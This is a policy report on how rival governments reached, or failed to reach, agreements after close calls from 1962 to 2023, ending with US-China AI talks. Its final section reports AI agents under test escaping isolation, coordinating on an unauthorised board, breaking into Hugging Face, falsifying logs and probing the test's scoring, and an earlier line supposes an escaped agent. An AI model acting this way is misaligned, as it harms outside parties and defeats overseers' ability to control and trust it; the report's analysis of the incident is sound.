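India and Pakistan needed an agreement quickly in January 1987, when India was holding Brasstacks, the largest military exercise in its history, in the desert state of Rajasthan, next to Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the number of troops at more than half a million, which seems high for the ten divisions and three brigades it lists. India's commander maintained that he was testing new methods of warfare. Grant Smith, an American diplomat, recalled in an oral history published by ADST (2017) that Pakistan saw the concentration of troops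 as a threat in itself.

Each government then reacted to the other's precautions. Pakistan kept its forces in forward positions after its own winter exercises. India accused it of failing to withdraw them and, in the second half of January, moved troops to the border. Smith recalled that India was mistaken about the position of a Pakistani division. The two armies soon faced each other within firing range.

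After five days of talks in New Delhi, the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan initialled an agreement on 4 February. The face-off had begun two weeks before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border*. During the talks, Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, accepted an Indian proposal and made the first move. The CIA's *PAKISTAN-INDIA* (1987) judged that this could give India a face-saving reason to respond in kind. India could read the move as an admission that Pakistan had caused the tension, while Zia could tell his critics that he had averted a war Pakistan would lose.

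The written terms were unusually concrete. According to the Indian government's account in the record of the Lok Sabha (1987), the lower house of India's parliament, both countries promised not to attack. They also agreed to withdraw their forces sector by sector, beginning with the corridor between the Ravi and Chenab rivers, where all forces would return to their peacetime positions within 15 days. The text specified which divisions had to leave, an armoured and an infantry division on the Pakistani side and a mountain division on the Indian side. Pakistan could keep two independent brigades nearby. Both countries would also lift their mines, close forward airfields and lower the readiness of their navies.

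The agreement did not restrict the exercise. The Press's *Border accord likely* (1987) reported that India's reluctance to limit its manoeuvres in Rajasthan had been a sticking point in the talks.

The two armies' heads of military operations monitored the withdrawal through regular contact. Neither country let in observers from the other or from a third state. CIA (1987) analysts had warned on 2 February that a simple freeze would be hard for either side to monitor, because troops were still moving, and would do little where the armies already occupied forward positions. A withdrawal to known bases was easier to check, because after 15 days a named division would be either back in its barracks or still at the front. The two sides could still withdraw at different rates, and with a few days left, the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1987) noted that India's withdrawal had so far been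 limited.

By 27 February the Indian government had told parliament that the withdrawal in the first sector was complete. A further agreement followed within days. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that this agreement would involve as many as 50,000 troops, after more than 75,000 had left the first sector. Withdrawing in stages meant that neither government had to give up its whole position at once, and each could check that the other had completed one step before agreeing to the next.

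The role of nuclear weapons is less certain. Pakistani diplomats and scientists warned that their country could respond with a nuclear attack. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, gave the best-known warning in an interview with an Indian journalist on 28 January. But the interview was not published until 1 March, almost a month after the first withdrawal agreement, so it cannot have frightened the public into supporting the agreement.

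India and Pakistan also signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude. Brasstacks probably made the subject more urgent, but Zia and the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, had already made the same promise orally in December 1985. The written agreement came 23 months after the crisis and entered into force only in January 1991. The two governments first exchanged lists in 1992 and kept exchanging them through the Kargil conflict of 1999. Neither can check that the other's list is complete. A site left off the list would lose the agreement's protection, which gives each government some reason to be honest, though it may value secrecy more.

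Once the troops had gone home, the two governments no longer had a deadline, and they took longer still to deal with what had caused the crisis. In April 1991, more than four years after Brasstacks, they agreed to tell each other about large exercises in advance. The stated purpose of the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Advance Notice of Military Exercises*, held in the PA-X database of peace agreements, is to prevent crises that arise from "misreading of the other side's intentions".

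### Matching cuts after the Moscow coup

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut off his communications, including his link to the nuclear command system. The coup collapsed on 21 August. Nobody is known to have tried to use a nuclear weapon, but for about three days it was unclear who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union was also breaking up, with thousands of small, movable warheads spread across republics that might soon be independent.

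President George H. W. Bush responded on 27 September with a televised speech. He said the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days later and 47 days after the plotters had announced that they were in charge. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, remove tactical weapons from ships, and take bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert. He also announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

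These promises, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, are the clearest example of reciprocal unilateral measures. The two governments didn't have to agree on a list. The United States kept its air-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe, and Gorbachev halted nuclear testing without a matching American commitment. The START treaty on strategic weapons, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed on 31 July, had taken nine years to negotiate. If Bush had insisted on a treaty for tactical weapons, the Soviet government would have collapsed before it was finished.

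Although the exchange was quick, Bush's measures took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). American officials had long resisted limits on naval nuclear weapons, and the coup gave the president a reason to overrule them. The American military also had less use for short-range weapons in Europe now that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved, so giving them up was a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1983.

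Neither leader offered a way to verify the cuts. Satellites could not count artillery shells in a bunker, and inspectors would have needed access to storage sites that both countries kept secret. The United States finished withdrawing its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons by July 1992. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, brought tactical warheads back from the other republics in the same period. These withdrawals greatly reduced the danger, and a treaty would probably have come too late to produce them.

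But the outside world never learned how many Russian warheads were destroyed and how many went into storage. American officials later complained that Russia had not met all its commitments, especially for its ground forces. Russian officials replied that the commitments were goodwill gestures that imposed no legal obligation. Without an agreed text or warhead count, neither government could prove its case to the other.

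### An inspected freeze in North Korea

In May 1994 North Korea began removing spent fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon. It did not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had already made. The fuel, about 8,000 rods, contained enough plutonium for several bombs. On 13 June North Korea announced that it was leaving the IAEA. The United States was seeking sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. It was also preparing to send more troops to South Korea, and its officials had studied an attack on the reactor complex.

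Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, on 16 June. Kim agreed to freeze the programme while North Korea and the United States negotiated, and to let the inspectors stay. North Korea would neither refuel the reactor nor extract plutonium from the spent fuel during the talks. The two governments confirmed the terms in letters, and President Clinton announced the result on 22 June, nine days after North Korea's announcement.

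A verified freeze in North Korea could start within days because IAEA inspectors and their cameras were already in place, and the two sides only had to agree not to remove them. If North Korea had expelled the inspectors in early June, verification would have depended on satellite images, which could show some activity outside the buildings but much less of what happened inside.

Negotiators signed the fuller text, the Agreed Framework, in Geneva on 21 October, 130 days after the June announcement. North Korea would freeze its reactor, two larger ones under construction and the plant for extracting plutonium, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors by a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was running. The Clinton administration treated the document as a political commitment rather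 than a treaty, but Congress still had to fund the oil, and deliveries often ran late.

IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze in November 1994 and stayed at Yongbyon for eight years. But the agreement postponed a full accounting of North Korea's earlier plutonium production until the new reactors were well advanced, and inspectors had no right to search the rest of the country. The count of Soviet missiles leaving Cuba was similarly limited, because inspectors could not search the island for any that remained.

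In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, away from the inspected sites. The officials said North Korea had admitted this, which North Korea later denied. The oil shipments stopped in November. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

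Critics say North Korea used the agreement to collect oil while it cheated. Defenders answer that it made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and that without a freeze it could have had enough for dozens of bombs. Both points can be true. It is harder to judge whether the United States should have let the freeze end over enrichment, which was at an early stage, when doing so immediately gave North Korea back the use of 8,000 fuel rods. Any American government would have found it difficult to keep sending oil to a country it had accused of breaking the agreement, but the spent fuel was the more urgent danger.

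### Early notification after Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 led to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Its failure to warn its neighbours was one of the main grievances, and Cold War opponents agreed on a rule against repeating it. That makes the case relevant here, even though Chernobyl was a real accident rather than a near miss and the convention is a multilateral treaty.

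Leaders on both sides called for an international warning system in May 1986, after the Chernobyl explosion. Government experts met in Vienna in July and August, and a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. It entered into force on 27 October. The experts could work from guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that the IAEA had published in 1985, which had not helped in April because they were voluntary.

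Under the convention, a state must immediately notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must tell them the time, place and nature of the accident. It sends further details as they become available, including the likely cause and the weather conditions that will carry the material, so it can give a warning before it understands what went wrong. Each state also keeps a contact point open at all hours.

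The duty covers civilian and military nuclear facilities but excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report if they choose. The five established nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they intended to report them.

The IAEA cannot inspect a plant to find out whether its government should have sent a warning. In practice, other countries can check by measuring radiation on their own territory, as Sweden did. This works well for large releases but less well for small ones. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 that probably came from the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and no government accepted responsibility. Because only tiny amounts reached other countries, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

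### How the cases compare

The table orders the agreements by speed. Elapsed time again runs from 28 October 1962 for the three Cuban Missile Crisis rows. It runs from 13 June 1994 for the North Korean rows, from about 21 January 1987 for the two India-Pakistan rows, and from the first *Walker* collision for the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

| Agreement | Days | Form | Content | Verification | Duration |
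|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's temporary freeze, 1994 | 9 | Oral promise, then letters | No refuelling or plutonium extraction during talks | IAEA inspectors already on site | Four months, until the Agreed Framework |
| Inspection of missiles leaving Cuba, 1962 | 10 | Letters and an agreed procedure | Removal of 42 declared missiles | American crews counted them from alongside | Finished four days later |
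| India–Pakistan troop withdrawal, 1987 | About 14 | Initialled minutes | Named forces return to peacetime positions | Contact between military operations chiefs | First sector finished within weeks |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | 47 | Reciprocal unilateral measures | Withdrawal of most tactical nuclear weapons | None | No end date; largely carried out |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | 130 | Signed political commitment | Plutonium freeze in return for oil and reactors | IAEA inspectors, seals and cameras | Eight years |
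| Chernobyl notification convention, 1986 | 153 | Multilateral treaty | Warning of accidents that may cross borders | None, apart from foreign radiation monitors | In force since October 1986 |
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | 235 | Memorandum | A direct line between leaders | Daily tests of the line | Open-ended, with later upgrades |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 281 | Treaty | No nuclear tests except underground | National technical means | In force since October 1963 |
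| India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear facilities, 1988 | About 710 | Treaty | No attacks; yearly lists of sites | None | In force since January 1991 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | 1,842 | Executive agreement | Rules of conduct and notice of dangerous activities | Crews' own observations and a yearly review | Still in effect at its fiftieth anniversary |

After close calls, rival governments agreed fastest on separating their forces. New ways to notify each other, such as the hotline and the Chernobyl convention, took five to eight months to set up. Verified limits on weapons were rarer, and each was either slow or narrow. In 1962 the Americans counted only declared missiles, inspectors in North Korea monitored only certain plants, and the test ban left out the explosions that were hardest to detect.

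The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are an exception to this pattern, because two governments made deep cuts within weeks. They acted this quickly by skipping verification, and both already wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. North Korea's temporary freeze, another exception, was quick and verified, but it relied on inspectors who were already there under earlier agreements. Neither the United States nor China has foreign inspectors in its AI data centres.

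The Incidents at Sea Agreement took five years, even though it limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. India and Pakistan were similarly slow to agree on advance notice of exercises. Governments can put off even confidence-building measures that are easy to accept. The collisions at sea were frequent and mostly minor, so no single incident forced a decision, whereas in January 1987 the Indian and Pakistani armies were already at the border.

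The day counts depend on which event starts the count. The Agreed Framework took 19 months if the count starts in March 1993, when North Korea first announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took 18 months if the count starts in November 1970, when the Soviet Union accepted talks. Neither choice changes the broad ranking much, because the three fastest arrangements all dealt with a visible and immediate danger at known places.

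Most of the longer agreements, such as the hotline memorandum and the test ban, drew on proposals that predated the emergency. The troop withdrawal of 1987 and the missile count of 1962 needed less preparation because officers on both sides already knew how to move a division or photograph a ship. All of these cases ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often a close call leads to one.

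## Why do many close calls produce no agreement?

Seven dangerous incidents between 1979 and 2023 each led to no agreement, an agreement years later, or one that never took effect. In several of them, the two governments already had a communication line or procedure for such an emergency but did not use it.

### Alarms that ended by themselves

The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 lasted only minutes. Software fed a simulated Soviet attack into the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Satellite data did not confirm the attack, and commanders stood down.

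During one false alarm in this period, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when the aide reported the mistake. The National Security Archive has dated the incident to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980.

American newspapers soon reported the November alarm. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply, based on a Pentagon draft, called Brezhnev's claims "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, found the wording gratuitously insulting. Moscow complained about the tone, and the exchange ended there.

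The United States and the Soviet Union already had crisis procedures when American screens showed a false missile attack in November 1979. They had the hotline, and in 1971 they had promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington could argue that the promise did not apply to the false alarm, because there were no real missiles to detect.

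The United States also didn't need Soviet help to fix the problem. New procedures kept training tapes off the main system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. When a 46-cent chip apparently caused more false alarms in June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alarm. He trusted that the officers who read the data would prevent a disaster.

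In the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, only one side knew anything had happened. Satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Sunlight on high clouds had probably triggered it. The Soviet government kept the episode secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Western governments learned only afterwards, partly from a British agent in the KGB, how worried some Soviet officials had been. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

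In September 1987, almost four years after Able Archer, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications about missile launches and other military matters. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting such centres since before the 1983 scares. Able Archer may have made President Reagan more receptive, but the two governments did not take up the idea together until their 1985 summit, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

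### A warning centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike, though some analysts doubt that he came close to ordering one.

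A shared warning centre could have reduced the risk of another such mistake. In 1998 the American and Russian presidents agreed to share data on missile launches, and in June 2000, more than five years after the rocket, they signed a memorandum for a joint centre in Moscow. The centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for damage, and relations later worsened.

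The United States and Russia ran a temporary centre in Colorado a few months before they signed the memorandum on a permanent one. Officials feared that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000, so American and Russian officers watched the same warning data there over the new year. The date change gave the two countries a fixed deadline for the temporary centre, whereas the permanent one could be postponed from year to year.

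### The maritime agreement of 1998

The United States and China already had an agreement on military safety at sea when a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that Chinese officials did not respond at first when senior Americans tried to reach them. China blamed the EP-3 for turning suddenly, while the American commander in the Pacific said that such planes fly straight and level. He also revealed that the United States had already protested dangerous Chinese interceptions.

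The 1998 agreement could do little about any of this. Its text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), provides for an annual meeting with an agenda that both sides approve, and for special meetings on specific problems if both consent. It doesn't set a minimum distance between aircraft, require either side to call the other after a collision, or establish a procedure for investigating one. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War associations.

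The two militaries met in Guam under the agreement five and a half months after the collision. China Daily's *China-US MMCA meeting concludes in Guam* (2001) reports only one result, a consensus to continue consultations.

Better rules might not have prevented the collision. Redden and Saunders (2012) argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that the existing rules were adequate and that China chose when to follow them. China regarded American surveillance near its coast as hostile and used risky manoeuvres to discourage the flights and voyages. If they are right, the manoeuvres were partly meant to be dangerous, and a safety agreement would have required China to give up a tactic it found useful.

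The two governments did agree on rules of behaviour for ships in November 2014, 13 years after the collision. They ran out of time to finish the section on aircraft and added it the following year. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* identifies aircraft as the most important safety issue between the two militaries.

Meetings under the 1998 agreement have also depended on the wider relationship. After NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, military contacts broke down, and officials had to plan the resumption of the maritime talks in January 2000, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* reports that China also suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. Washington also restricted contacts after the EP-3 collision. In August 2022, Beijing suspended the maritime talks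 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, after a gap of more than two years between meetings, according to The Washington Times (2024).

The United States and China have both treated their military meetings as a favour they can withdraw. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, held their 1980 meeting despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the US–China talks were active again in November 2026, when the two militaries met in Shanghai and reviewed how they had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

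### Unused hotlines

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China described it as a civilian weather balloon, while American officials said it carried surveillance equipment. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way.

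The line worked, so better equipment would have made no difference. Beijing declined to talk, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The Moscow–Washington hotline did not oblige anyone to reply either, but it carried written messages, which can arrive even if the recipient is too angry to talk.

India's accidental missile launch shows that an admission of fault doesn't necessarily lead to an agreement. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, killing no one. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their militaries to warn it, and requested a joint investigation. But India conducted its own and dismissed three air force officers.

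The two countries already notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, but that agreement did not cover cruise missiles. They did not extend it to cruise missiles, which would have been a modest step. Covering accidental launches would also have required them to change the kind of event they had to report, and they did not do that either.

### Testing five explanations

Five conditions might separate the successful cases from these events: both leaders knew of the danger, both felt exposed to it, a draft already existed, each side could easily check compliance, and nobody disputed who was to blame. The entries below are judgments, and historians could argue with several of them. "Draft" includes earlier proposals and agreements that already covered similar events.

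| Event | Agreement | Both knew | Both exposed | Draft | Cheap to check | Blame disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Within days to months | Yes | Yes | For the later agreements | Mostly | Yes |
| Naval collisions, 1967–70 | After years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Within months | After two days | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Indian exercise, 1987 | Within weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
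| Moscow coup, 1991 | Within weeks | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| North Korean reactor, 1994 | Within days | Yes | Yes | Partly | At known sites | Yes |
| American false alarm, 1979 | None | Yes | Mainly Moscow | Yes | No | No |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | None | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Able Archer, 1983 | After almost four years | Not fully | Mainly Moscow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Signed after five years, never carried out | Yes | Mainly Russia | No | Yes | No |
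| EP-3 collision, 2001 | None for 13 years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indian missile, 2022 | None | Yes | Mainly Pakistan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shared knowledge of a close call looks necessary for an agreement, since governments cannot negotiate over an event that one of them has concealed. But it was not enough in 1979, 1995 or 2001.

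Mutual exposure fits the cases best. Both sides felt endangered in all six successful cases, while in the others one side usually worried more. Redden and Saunders similarly attribute the American–Soviet naval agreement to fear of escalation, increasingly similar surveillance operations and improving relations. In 2012 they found all three factors too weak between the United States and China. American planes flew along China's coast, for example, but China did not do the same off California. Doshi (2020) expected this to change as the Chinese military operated further from home and both sides came to have similar interests in managing crises. The balloon incident was an early test of that view. The unanswered call counts against it, although the resumption of talks in 2024 is more encouraging.

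A weakness of this explanation is that historians usually rely on what leaders did afterwards to infer that they felt exposed. If an agreement counts as evidence of that feeling, the feeling will appear to explain agreements even when it did not cause them.

A draft helps governments act faster once they want a deal, but it does not make them want one. India and Pakistan had no draft when they agreed to withdraw troops in 1987, whereas the United States and China had a signed agreement in 2001 and a working telephone line in 2023.

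Ease of verification does not distinguish the close calls that led to agreements from those that did not, either. It is easy to tell whether someone has answered a telephone or flown too close to a plane. Yet in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced deep nuclear cuts that neither could verify.

Disputes over blame did not always prevent agreement. They made the EP-3 crisis harder to settle because China demanded an apology. But the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement even though they disagreed about who had caused the Cuban crisis, and India and Pakistan reached one in 1987 even though each accused the other of threatening moves. Those agreements worked because they specified where ships and troops would go without assigning blame.

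Unlike missiles in Cuba or armies at a border, a false alarm is over before anyone can negotiate, and the government whose system failed can fix it alone. Many AI near misses would be similar. A laboratory could shut down an escaped AI agent, and the laboratory's government could then treat the matter as closed.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

Limiting weapons is harder than setting up a hotline, and rivals seldom do it even when both would save money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to what inspectors see beyond the weapons they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also reveal how to attack the base. Fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, they argue, because a state could admit enough inspectors to make cheating obvious.

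Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal deters cheating if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, *G* is the gain from successful arming, and *k* is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and it includes *p* because a successful programme also becomes known.

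Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *p* is 10 percent. Monitoring must then catch at least a third of attempts in each period. If *p* rises to 20 percent, monitoring must catch at least 88 percent. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Inspection must also stay below the level of openness at which the monitoring state would gain more by using what it had learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the openness one side needs to detect cheating is no more than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit on openness, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

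Rivals may fail to reach an agreement after a close call because the inspections needed to verify it could also reveal information useful for an attack. Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that guarded him, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors saw. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its defences were. AI raises a similar difficulty, since the same chips can serve civilian and military users.

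Better inspection methods can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. From 1980 to 1983, the United States sought visits "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one production site, they used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

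But the Soviet leadership had also changed by then. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet political leaders came to think their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical problems matter only once both sides are open to a deal. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, also gives more weight to politics, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. The Moscow coup fits that argument well.

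The inspection problem helps explain why quick limits on weapons tend to be narrow, as the missile count of 1962 was. It explains little about the unanswered call of 2023, because answering a telephone reveals almost nothing.

In this model, a near miss could help by making conflict look more damaging, which increases the value of a deal. In the example with the faster programme, doubling *S* to 40 would reduce the required detection rate from 88 to 31 percent. But the near miss would not change how much an inspector could learn inside a factory.

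### What governments learn from a scare

Research on nuclear learning suggests that governments often draw the narrowest lesson they can from a close call. In 1987 the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished simple learning, in which leaders find better means to the same goals, from complex learning, in which they reconsider the goals. The response to the 1979 alarm was simple learning, because officials changed how they tested computers but kept the same approach to Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that defence officials blamed chips and tapes because they were reluctant to admit organisational failures.

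Political scientists who study "focusing events" examine when a shock puts a problem on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the concept, describes these events as sudden, rare, actually or potentially harmful, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 does not meet the last condition. John Kingdon's related work on American policymaking found that opportunities for policy change pass quickly and favour people who already have a proposal ready. The opportunity in November 1979 was especially short because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month.

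A close call can also lead to an arms build-up, because a frightened government may conclude that it needs more weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major political-military crises between the United States and China since 1949, and argues that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 helped lay the groundwork for China's later military expansion.

### How far the cases can be trusted

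The matching nuclear cuts of 1991 support Baker and colleagues' claim that severe threats can lead rivals to cooperate quickly. But their only examples are the Cuban Missile Crisis and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were a catastrophe rather than a near miss and gave rival governments a common enemy. Neither example shows how often severe threats fail to produce cooperation. Baker and colleagues also suggest that states might cooperate only if they can verify compliance, but governments have often agreed to exchange warnings without verification.

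Thirteen events are not enough to show which of the five conditions matters most. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never appear. The events are also not independent, because the United States was a main party in ten of them, and a single hotline or bad relationship affected several events. Both US–China events ended without a prompt agreement, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

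Six successes out of 13 is also not a reliable estimate of how often close calls produce agreements. Researchers looking for precedents choose cases that produced agreements, and those looking for warnings choose famous failures. Both leave out many lesser scares, and governments may have kept others secret. A version of this table compiled in 1985 would have omitted Petrov's false alarm, because almost nobody outside the Soviet government knew about it.

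## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and did an incident prompt it?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of this limits what either country may build, and neither government has published rules for the channel.

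The two governments announced the channel about ten weeks after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and data. The governments had agreed to hold talks two months before the attack, so it did not prompt them, but it may have influenced what they discussed.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their San Francisco summit in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, that meeting led to an agreement later that year on human control over nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

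In their November 2024 agreement, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by promising this, because neither had said that it wanted a machine to decide. Neither could check the other's compliance without access to its nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets.

The promise also does not rule out AI in the steps before a decision, such as analysing radar data. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, his government could still say that a human had been in control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines for its use there, and to extend the 2024 promise to Britain, France and Russia.

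### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important results. He said they could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda, saying that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

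Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, two Chinese scholars proposed channels for communicating about AI incidents, though neither spoke for the government. On 12 May Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, listed such channels among the narrow steps that the two countries could take together. She warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. She added that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone.

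They also had a specific model to worry about, Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy institute in Beijing, cited it as an example of how fast AI capabilities were advancing.

The two presidents had also arranged to meet next in the autumn, when Xi would visit Washington, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit.

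Reports that the United States and China signed an AI pact in May or June 2026 remain unconfirmed. They are hard to reconcile with later news coverage, which described the talks planned for September as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their ability to break into computer systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood, two organisations that study AI risks, published reports of their own.

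METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

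The break-in itself caused harm. Whether it was also a near miss depends on what else the agents could have reached, and nobody has shown publicly how close they came to causing worse harm.

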